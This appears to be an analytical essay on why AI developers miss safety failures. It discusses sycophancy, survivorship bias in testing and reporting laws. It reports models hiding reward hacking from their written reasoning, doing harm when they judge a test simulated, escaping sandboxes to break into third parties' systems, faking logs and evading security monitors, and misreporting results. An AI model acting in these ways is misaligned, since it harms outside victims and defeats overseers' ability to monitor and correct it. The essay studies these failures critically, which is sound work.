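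Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that 90% of updates do well in a trial with users, whether or not they are sycophantic. After a successful trial, the chance that an update is sycophantic is still 10%. If flattery helps an update do well in the trial, success should make managers slightly more suspicious. Suppose also that testers object to 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. An objection then raises the chance from 10% to 25%. If staff would find and fix the problem during a delay, delaying is worthwhile whenever a sycophantic release would do more than four times as much harm as the delay.

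Commercial pressure is the third possibility. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the *New York Times* investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. The Decoder writes that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that HH was too sycophantic, and that management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement.

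OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The *Times* account is hard to dismiss because the paper spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. But they were speaking after the model had become widely known as sycophantic, and could easily have remembered a vague complaint as a precise one. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in describing the warning as vague.

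Documents from before the release would help to show which explanation is right. If testers wrote that the model was too sycophantic and managers replied with figures on daily use, commercial pressure would be the best explanation. If managers pointed to earlier updates where the numbers had proved right despite testers' worries, that would suggest a competency trap. If managers looked for a test that could confirm the testers' doubts and found none, the missing test probably mattered most. The three explanations can also combine, since a company that profits from engagement has more reason to perfect its measures of engagement.

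Investigators may eventually see such documents. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026, attorneys general from 42 states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention. Eight states sued in October, arguing that OpenAI had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, then abused users' trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). So far these are allegations. OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for young people, but that no system could be perfect.

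OpenAI's later conduct could also provide evidence. A new sycophancy test will sometimes give a bad score to a model that users love. If managers then hold the model back, the missing test was probably the main problem in April 2025, but if they release it anyway, the problem was something else.

### Adding a test or changing the rule

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality and other behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to acting on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good.

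The two remedies illustrate Argyris and Schön's distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people correct an error by changing their methods or assumptions but keep the same standards for success. In double-loop learning, they also change the standards. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) gives the example of a thermostat set to 68°F. Turning the heating on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning, while asking whether 68°F is the right setting would be double-loop learning.

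Adding a sycophancy test is mostly single-loop learning, because a model still has to do well on its measurements and there is now one more of them. The test is worth having because it covers a known gap, but it may miss the next kind of failure. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, warn that organisations often respond to an incident by adding a guardrail, without revising the judgement behind the incident. They recommend asking whether a failure shows that a threshold was wrong or that people were ignoring something altogether. By that standard, OpenAI did more than tighten a threshold, because it had not previously measured sycophancy before a release.

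Letting testers' doubts block a launch goes further, because it changes what managers accept as a good enough reason to stop. They could now hold back a release over a problem that no test can measure yet, which was unlikely under the old rule.

Even this may not change the underlying standard for a good release. If a good release is still one that users like, testers are another way to predict what users will like after a few weeks. OpenAI's first post-mortem promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement on instant ratings, but someone with an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot might be satisfied with it for years. A fuller change would be to ask whether the model is good for people, and to accept a less popular one if necessary. OpenAI wrote that it places significant weight on people's welfare, but it is harder to say how much popularity it would give up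 to protect it. Argyris and Schön would expect this kind of conflict between goals to divide people inside the company.

The first remedy could also weaken the second. Levinthal and March argue that a fix at one level of an organisation relieves the pressure for change at another. Argyris describes a large newspaper whose top managers were rivals and insisted that a tighter financial information system would help. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were hidden in the new system. At OpenAI, a good sycophancy score could give managers a reason to overrule a tester who still thinks a model's behaviour is off, even though the tester may have noticed something the test doesn't measure.

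The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes OpenAI's post-mortem at length, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). That is a fair reading of this release, but trusting vibe checks over test results would be a poor general rule. People who talk to a model can detect faults that nobody thought to measure, but they can also miss rare ones, as Anthropic's employees probably did when they preferred the version of Mythos 5 that the company released. A sensible rule would let a developer delay a release because these people had doubts, but not excuse a bad test result because they liked the model.

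Testers with a veto will also be wrong sometimes. They are a small group with similar training, while the product has hundreds of millions of users with different tastes. In the earlier example, three out of four objections concern an update that is not sycophantic. If the first few vetoes delay harmless releases, managers may conclude that the new rule doesn't work and go back to relying on the numbers. A competency trap would keep the old routine in place in this way. To avoid this, a company could commit to the rule for a fixed number of releases and expect the early ones to go badly.

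OpenAI would also have to find out whether the testers were right. When their doubts could not stop a release, the company could have learned this by recording each doubt beforehand and checking what happened afterwards. Once testers can block a model, it loses that evidence for the models they block, because those never reach users. OpenAI proposed an extra stage of testing in which volunteers try a model before its general release. This could recover some of the evidence while exposing far fewer people, but only if the company measured more than how much the volunteers liked the model.

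Keeping score also has a drawback. Li and Zhao point out that a lasting record of who got what wrong can make people less candid, and a tester who has raised two false alarms may keep quiet about a third suspicion. Repeatedly overruling testers might have a similar effect. In a simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), organisations ended up knowing more when their members adopted the official view slowly, because an organisation can learn only from people who still disagree with it. Testers who quickly learn to trust the numbers no longer provide much of a check on them.

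If OpenAI held back a release because testers objected, even though users were happy with it, that would be evidence that it had kept its promise about testers' doubts. A low sycophancy score for a later model would not show this, because the new tests alone could produce it. The lesson does not seem to have spread far beyond product launches, since OpenAI let its hacking evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June 2026, more than a year after the promise.

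## Tests that remove visible faults and leave hidden ones

Adding a test, as OpenAI did for sycophancy in 2025, removes some faulty models, so the faults it can detect become rarer in released models. Other faults get through as before and make up a larger share of those that remain, but developers have few examples of them to study. This survivorship bias can mislead a developer even when all its tests work as intended.

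### One thousand candidate models

Suppose developers test 1,000 candidate models, 100 of which have a serious flaw. Half of the flawed models show the flaw openly, and the tests catch 90% of them. The other half behave well during testing, and the tests catch only 10% of them.

| Type of model | Tested | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Openly flawed | 50 | 45 | 5 |
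| Flawed, but well behaved under test | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The tests cut the share of flawed models from 10% to 5.3% (50 of 950). But 45 of the 50 flawed models that pass have the hidden kind of flaw, while 45 of the 50 that developers catch have the open kind. Staff who study the caught models therefore learn mostly about a kind of flaw that is now rare in the products.

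Developers will also overrate their tests. A developer might check a test by building 50 flawed models that resemble the ones the test caught before, 45 with visible faults and five with hidden ones. The test would catch about 41 of them, or 82%, although it caught only half of the flawed models in the original group.

If developers raised the detection rate for open flaws from 90% to 99%, the share of flawed models among those that pass would fall from 5.3% to 4.8%. Raising the rate for hidden flaws from 10% to 20% would reduce that share slightly more, but developers have only five examples of hidden flaws to work from.

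In this example, developers throw away every model that fails. In practice they often retrain it, which can make things worse. Suppose retraining removes the flaw from 30 of the 50 caught models and teaches the other 20 only to behave well under test. If 18 of those 20 then pass, 68 of the 998 passing models are flawed, or 6.8%, even though nearly every model has passed.

Customers also filter out visible faults. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system at scale, so many of the failures that matter in use look plausible. They also describe "calibration debt", which builds up when people rely on a system more after each satisfactory use without checking whether it deserves the extra trust. They don't estimate how common plausible-looking failures are, and an estimate would be hard to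 produce because, on their account, users overlook them.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Some faults are easiest to see in a model's written reasoning. A model that is about to cheat on a coding task often writes that it is going to. If training penalises such statements, the model can score better either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

Google has published figures from a run in which this happened by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

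| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Developers often follow a training run on a dashboard of live charts. A chart of suspicious statements in the reasoning would have shown a 61% fall, and staff could easily have concluded that the penalty was working, even though signs of cheating in the solutions had risen by about a quarter.

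If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who estimated the number of hacks from the number of suspicious terms, using the ratio from the start of training, would have gotten 39 instead of 126.

The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so anyone reading transcripts would have found plenty of them. The trend was more misleading than any single measurement, because training had changed how closely the model's reasoning matched what it did. A developer would expect to see a falling line whether the model had stopped cheating or had stopped writing about it. Only the second measure, taken from the solutions, could show which had happened.

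In a comparable Google run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, statements about hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall. But this compares only two runs, and features of a solution are an imperfect sign of cheating. The effect may also vary between developers. Cheng notes that Gemini models can control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's can, and that nobody knew how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this when it came out, because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

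Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy may not be enough to keep the reasoning reliable. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open-source models trained with and without a common penalty for drifting too far from their earlier behaviour. Although this penalty is not aimed at shortcuts, models trained with it learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Models trained without it misbehaved more in other tests, so a developer choosing between the two might well pick the model trained with the penalty, whose reasoning was less reliable.

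### Accidental training at Anthropic

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in its own training. In its 31 August post, it disclosed that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It tries hard to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the problem to several configuration errors, and in April it froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

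Anthropic did not say in that post how large the fraction was or which models were involved, and it gave no before-and-after figures like Google's. These details matter for the investigation of the July intrusions. In September, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they trusted models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than their other methods, because researchers have the most experience with those two. If accidental training had changed how a model's reasoning related to its actions, experience with earlier models would be a poorer guide to interpreting that reasoning.

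During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training tasks for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. If a monitor flags 90% of flawed tasks and reviewers wrongly dismiss a third of those warnings, the process catches only 60% of the flawed tasks. The dismissed warnings are also recorded as the monitor's errors, which makes it look less accurate than it is and gives reviewers a reason to dismiss more of its warnings. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

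### What the audit of Mythos 5 missed

An audit can also miss a fault because it never creates the situation in which the fault appears. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the system card, a document of test results that developers publish with a new model, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. It also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated it knew these actions were transgressive.

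The audit had therefore found this kind of fault, but it did not show how severe the fault could be. One reason is that an overall score can hide a serious problem in a rare situation. If a model does serious harm in 80% of runs of one scenario out of 200, that adds only 0.4 percentage points to the average. Anthropic's audit had a worse problem, because it included no situation like the one in July.

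After the incidents, Anthropic built a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times on each model, with software simulating the outside world. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A second test used ordinary coding and data tasks that a model could finish only by crossing a boundary of its test environment.

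| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 looked similar in the audit but differ widely in the hacking exercise. With 150 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 75% to 87%, far from every other model's. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are too close to rank.

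The second test would have led to different conclusions. Mythos 5 does worse on it than most models but better than Sonnet 4.6, so it would not have seemed unusual. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary, and a developer with only this test might have decided that the problem was solved, even though Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of its runs in the hacking exercise.

Anthropic modelled the hacking exercise on known incidents, the worst of which involved Mythos 5. This favours the other models, as the replays of the original transcripts did, so some of the improvement from 82% to 33% may come from the choice of test.

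The absolute figures are also hard to interpret. An AI auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. If they arise once in 100,000 tasks, a 33% rate would mean one severe action in about 300,000 tasks, which could still amount to many in a popular product.

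Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating attacked in 38% of runs, which shows that the test can produce an attack. The margin of error, roughly 26% to 52%, is what about 50 runs would give. If Anthropic ran each production model as many times, then by the 3/n rule a clean record would still be compatible with an attack rate of 6%. The deliberately trained model was also openly flawed, so its attacks don't show whether the test can detect a model whose flaws are hidden.

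### The models were right that it was a test

In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm during the hacking exercise, it had judged the situation to be fake in some way. In 76% of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after writing that the environment was a simulation.

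The models were right that the exercise was simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model that does harm only when it has correctly recognised a simulation would be safe with real systems. Another model might decide that its surroundings are simulated whenever a task seems to require harm. Both would write the same things and get the same score in this exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that the systems in the July intrusions were simulated when they were real, so there is good reason to suspect that it is closer to the second kind. There is no equivalent evidence about Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

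The rate of severe harm in the exercise is the product of two others:

P(harm) = P(judges it fake) × P(harm given that judgement)

A model could improve on the first just because the simulation became more convincing. An improvement on the second is more reassuring, because it means the model holds back even when it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic found that the newer models did better on both, but did not separate their contributions to the fall from 82% to around 30%. That breakdown would be worth publishing.

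Training may have encouraged the habit. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. The model was again right that the setting was simulated, and nobody was harmed. But a model that spends most of its training in simulations may come to assume, when in doubt, that it is in another simulation.

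### When models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can look better or worse than it is. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of tasks it thinks are real work and 5% of those it suspects are tests. If a new version has the same habits but recognises 80% of tests instead of 20%, its measured cheating rate falls from 25% to 10%, although customers would notice no change. Another model might do harm in 60% of runs when it thinks its surroundings are simulated and 5% when it thinks they are real. The same increase in recognition would raise its measured rate of harm from 16% to 49%, again with no change in real use.

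Developers now routinely measure models' awareness of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and had an AI judge score each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema, who compiled these figures, complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, in direction or size. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether to adjust the other results in the system card up or down.

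An earlier system card has the same problem. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also said much more often than previous models that it might be in a test. Sonnet 5 later had the lowest rate of severe harm in the hacking exercise, at 12%. It may be more careful in general or only when it notices a test, and these figures can't distinguish between the two.

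An outside experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to tell the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

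A developer could not have corrected for the problem by studying the older model, because the rate without the line was 1.1 times the rate with it for Fable 5.1 and nearly five times for Fable 5.2. Even the 34% may underestimate the rate in real work, since the model may have treated some of those runs as possible tests too.

The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. The post also reports results on a broader set of such traps, where Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that when the automatic grader marked some cases as cheating, peralice at first assumed the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own solutions. Anthropic's reviewers had also dismissed true warnings, and that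 mistake is easier to make when a model has a good reputation.

### How well other evidence corrects the bias

Testing is still useful. In the opening example, it removes half of the flawed models, and developers have fixed some visible faults in real models before release. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy.

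Developers can reduce the bias with held-out tests, which they keep apart from training and from decisions about which model to release. Anthropic's test of biased reasoning was close to a held-out test, because until the summer the company had not tracked the fault closely or measured it across training runs. On the test's 10-point scale, where lower is better, most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Nobody had been training models to pass the test, so the improvement is fairly strong evidence of a real change, stronger than a similar improvement on a measure that staff had been watching.

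The test had only 12 scenarios, each run five times. Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, averaged about 2.4, so progress has not been steady. This test alone would not have identified Mythos 5 as the most dangerous model, since several older ones scored worse. A held-out test also becomes less reliable with use. Anthropic has added tests of these behaviours to its standard checks before release, and each time it uses them to choose between two versions of a model, the chosen version is a little more likely to have passed by luck or by recognising the test.

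Using a wider variety of tests helps if they have different blind spots. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. If one test catches n₁ flawed models, another catches n₂, and m are in both groups, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose developers give the 1,000 models a second test with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first. Each test catches 50 flawed models, and about 41 are caught by both, so the estimated total number of flawed models is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the tests have found 59, so the developers would conclude that only two flawed models remain, when the true number is 41. If the second test caught half of each kind, the two groups would share only 25 models and the estimate would be 100, which is correct.

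Anthropic's two new tests gave usefully different results for Mythos 5.1. But both ran on the same auditing software, with an AI model inventing the surroundings, so a model that recognised one as a test could probably recognise the other. A better second test would resemble ordinary work. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a public coding task with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted as a trap, the model cheated. It seemed about as bad as Opus 5.5 on this sort of behaviour, despite scoring much better on the traps. That was only one task, though, and it would take many more to measure the gap.

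Evidence from deployment covers situations that no tester thought to build. It reveals visible faults quickly, as when users and staff noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend. It is much less effective for hidden faults, and Anthropic found the July intrusions only by searching stored transcripts. Real use doesn't fully solve the problem of test awareness either, because a model can mistake real systems for a test, as Mythos 5 did.

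Still, events outside the planned tests changed Anthropic's view when its audit had not. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining that the recent incidents had made it less certain. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on both of the new tests, so Anthropic had evidently not taken the better scores as proof that the risk had fallen.

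## Which failures get counted: company searches, databases and reporting laws

An incident can correct a developer's beliefs, as one did at Anthropic, but only if somebody notices and records it. Failures are more likely than successes to go unnoticed or unrecorded.

### How missing failures flatter a risky practice

*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) provides the standard model of this problem. Organisations learn by watching others, but they can watch only the ones that have survived, and books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. Denrell showed that a risky practice can then seem to improve performance even if it makes no difference on average.

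Suppose 1,000 companies choose between two practices, 500 to each. The cautious practice always returns 5. The risky one returns 10 half the time and −4 half the time, for an average of 3. Companies that lose money close, and nobody studies them. An observer finds 500 cautious companies earning 5 and about 250 risky ones earning 10, and concludes that the risky practice is twice as good. If the cautious companies switch, their average return falls from 5 to 3. The next observer won't see this drop, because half of the companies that switched will have closed and the rest will be earning 10.

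Seeing some of the failures helps less than one might expect. If a share v of the failed companies stays visible, the risky practice appears to return an average of

(10 − 4v) / (1 + v)

When half of the failures are visible, this is still 5.3, so the risky practice looks slightly better than the cautious one. Observers rank the two correctly only if they see more than five ninths (about 56%) of the failures.

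If the risky practice's good result were 14 instead of 10, both practices would average 5, but survivors would still report 14 for the risky practice and 5 for the other. Denrell argued that the same bias makes it look wise to act on little information and to put all resources into a few projects.

AI developers rarely close after a safety failure, but they can keep it private, which hides it from outsiders much as closing would. A company deciding how strictly to isolate its hacking tests can see its rivals' new models and published scores, but may never hear about their tests that went wrong. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not prove they had had none. Meta disclosed one within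 days of the Hugging Face announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### What a company can miss in its own records

A developer may not know about its own failures either. Anthropic wrote in August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If that were a random 10% sample, it would have a 90% chance of missing an incident confined to one run, and about a two-in-three chance of missing one that happened in four runs.

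In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found evidence of a fourth incident that had been in the company's files for about seven months. In that incident, which happened in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task.

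All four incidents happened in test environments that were supposed to be offline. A search that starts from people's beliefs about which tests were online is likely to skip the runs where those beliefs are wrong, which are the most important to check.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The scan could miss incidents by not flagging their transcripts, and Claude could fail to recognize incidents in the transcripts it reviewed.

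| Step | What Anthropic did | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting transcripts | Gathered hacking tests, many other evaluations, training tasks and logs of subordinate agents | Runs from sources it left out, or with incomplete transcripts |
| First scan | Looked for signs such as public internet addresses | Harm inside the company's own network, or misconduct that left no such sign |
| Claude's review | Judged the transcripts that the scan had picked out | Cases where the model's explanation persuaded the reviewer |
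| Reporting | Compared what it found with the four known incidents | Milder events, which fell below that level of severity |

The risk in the review step is real, because Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's monitors in this way. The total also depends on the severity threshold, which excludes the milder actions on real websites that Anthropic reported in October.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, but it could still have missed some. If a search finds each incident with probability s, it finds all four with probability s⁴, so a search that misses half of all incidents would still find these four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

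The formula ecologists use to estimate fish populations would be misleading here too, because it assumes that the two searches were independent. The July search found three incidents and the wider one found four, including those three, so the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3, or four, with none left to find. But both searches relied on AI reviewers, and Anthropic designed the second after studying the results of the first.

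Anthropic could test the search's accuracy by planting 60 invented incidents of several kinds among the transcripts. If the search found them all, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below about 5%, at least for incidents like those.

The two searches also give very different failure rates. The first three incidents involved six runs, or one in about 24,000 of the transcripts in the July search. All four incidents involved seven runs, or one in about 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. The second rate is thousands of times lower because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which such an attack was unlikely or impossible. A useful rate would include only runs in which Claude could reach outside systems and had some reason to attack them, and there were far fewer of those.

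Sometimes a monitor correctly raises an alarm, but a person dismisses it and the failure isn't counted. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Workload may be part of the reason. By spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that the monitors flagged. A later search may find a transcript that nobody has read, as happened with the one from January, but people have less reason to reopen a case that a colleague has closed.

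### Databases built from the news

Outside the companies, much of the public record of AI failures comes from the press. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, usually with a link to a news story. Editors decide whether to accept it, and they group reports of the same event under one number. The database had more than 1,000 numbered incidents by 2025.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software. The software scans news from around the world, picks out stories about harm or possible harm from AI, and groups those that seem to describe the same event. It can cover far more stories than human editors can, and the monitor's totals are much larger. But software can also count one event as two, or two as one, so a difference between the two collections may reflect how they count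 as much as what happened.

Both collections mostly miss events that no journalist has heard about. The victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed the July intrusions, so the intrusions might never have appeared in either collection if the company had kept quiet.

Press coverage also exaggerates some failures. The first chatbot to give a certain kind of dangerous advice makes the news, but the fiftieth may not. A mistake by a famous company attracts more reporters than the same mistake by a small one. A database editor can file a hundred articles about the Hugging Face breach as one incident, but readers who saw all that coverage may still come to think such breaches are common.

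For these reasons, a rising count does not show that AI systems are failing more often. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures recorded

Suppose that a million uses of AI lead to 1,000 failures one year, and the press reports 10% of them. The next year, people use AI three times as much, the failure rate falls by a third, and the press, now more interested, reports 20% of the failures. There are now 2,000 failures, and the database grows by 400 incidents instead of 100, even though each use has become safer.

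A large enough rise in recorded failures can still show that the failure rate has risen. If exposure has tripled and the share of failures recorded has at most doubled, those two changes can explain no more than a sixfold increase. A tenfold increase would then mean that the failure rate had risen by at least two thirds. But the public has poor figures for exposure and almost none for the share recorded.

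That share can also change suddenly. OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its old transcripts, and journalists began looking for similar cases. Mission Local reports that Reuters then connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a rise beginning in July, even though some of them happened in January and May.

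### What the reporting laws require

Reporting laws could fill part of this gap by requiring developers to disclose events that no journalist knows about. Singer and colleagues say one aim of California's SB 53 is to generate evidence for future policy. How much evidence it generates depends on which events it requires developers to report.

California's *SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Illinois's SB 315 largely follows both laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and Arnold and Llerena found that it defines the term identically. The reporting deadlines differ. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains those in Illinois, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains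 those in the European Union.

| Law | In force | What triggers a report | Usual deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
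| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one has occurred | A state agency and the attorney general |
| EU, AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

All three states allow only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, on providers that break the rules for general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

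California and New York require reports only about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, more of those models could fall outside the requirement.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported

Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the breach would not have triggered reporting in California, Illinois or New York. KQED reported that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised the law as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than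 $1 billion in damage.

The wording of the laws is less clear. The question is hypothetical in New York and Illinois because neither state's law was in force in July. In California, the Assembly's summary leaves out the fourth category, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, which is the only category that doesn't require actual harm.

The exclusion KQED cites comes from the same category, but it is narrower than KQED suggests. The law excludes "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and the evaluation was hardly designed to elicit an escape that its organisers were trying to prevent.

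Evidence of deception has become stronger since July, when Arnold and Llerena examined the law and pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local has since reported METR's finding that agents faked parts of their activity logs. The Next Web reports that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans.

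The remaining condition is that the event demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. Two of these are evading its developer's control and carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a human did it. The breach fits both. It did nowhere near $1 billion in damage, but the fourth category requires only that an event demonstrate a greater risk of such damage.

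Whether this one did so is a matter of judgement. It showed that agents could attack a company for days without anyone directing them, and that their developer might not notice. That could reasonably raise estimates of the chance of a much larger attack. On the other hand, as Arnold and Llerena note, most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions. The law doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as "material" or what to measure it against. The state official who told legislators that the breach did not meet the threshold gave a defensible reading of the law, but not the only possible one. Arnold and Llerena's answer in July, "arguably not", is more accurate than a flat no, and the later evidence of deception makes it somewhat harder to rule out that a report was required.

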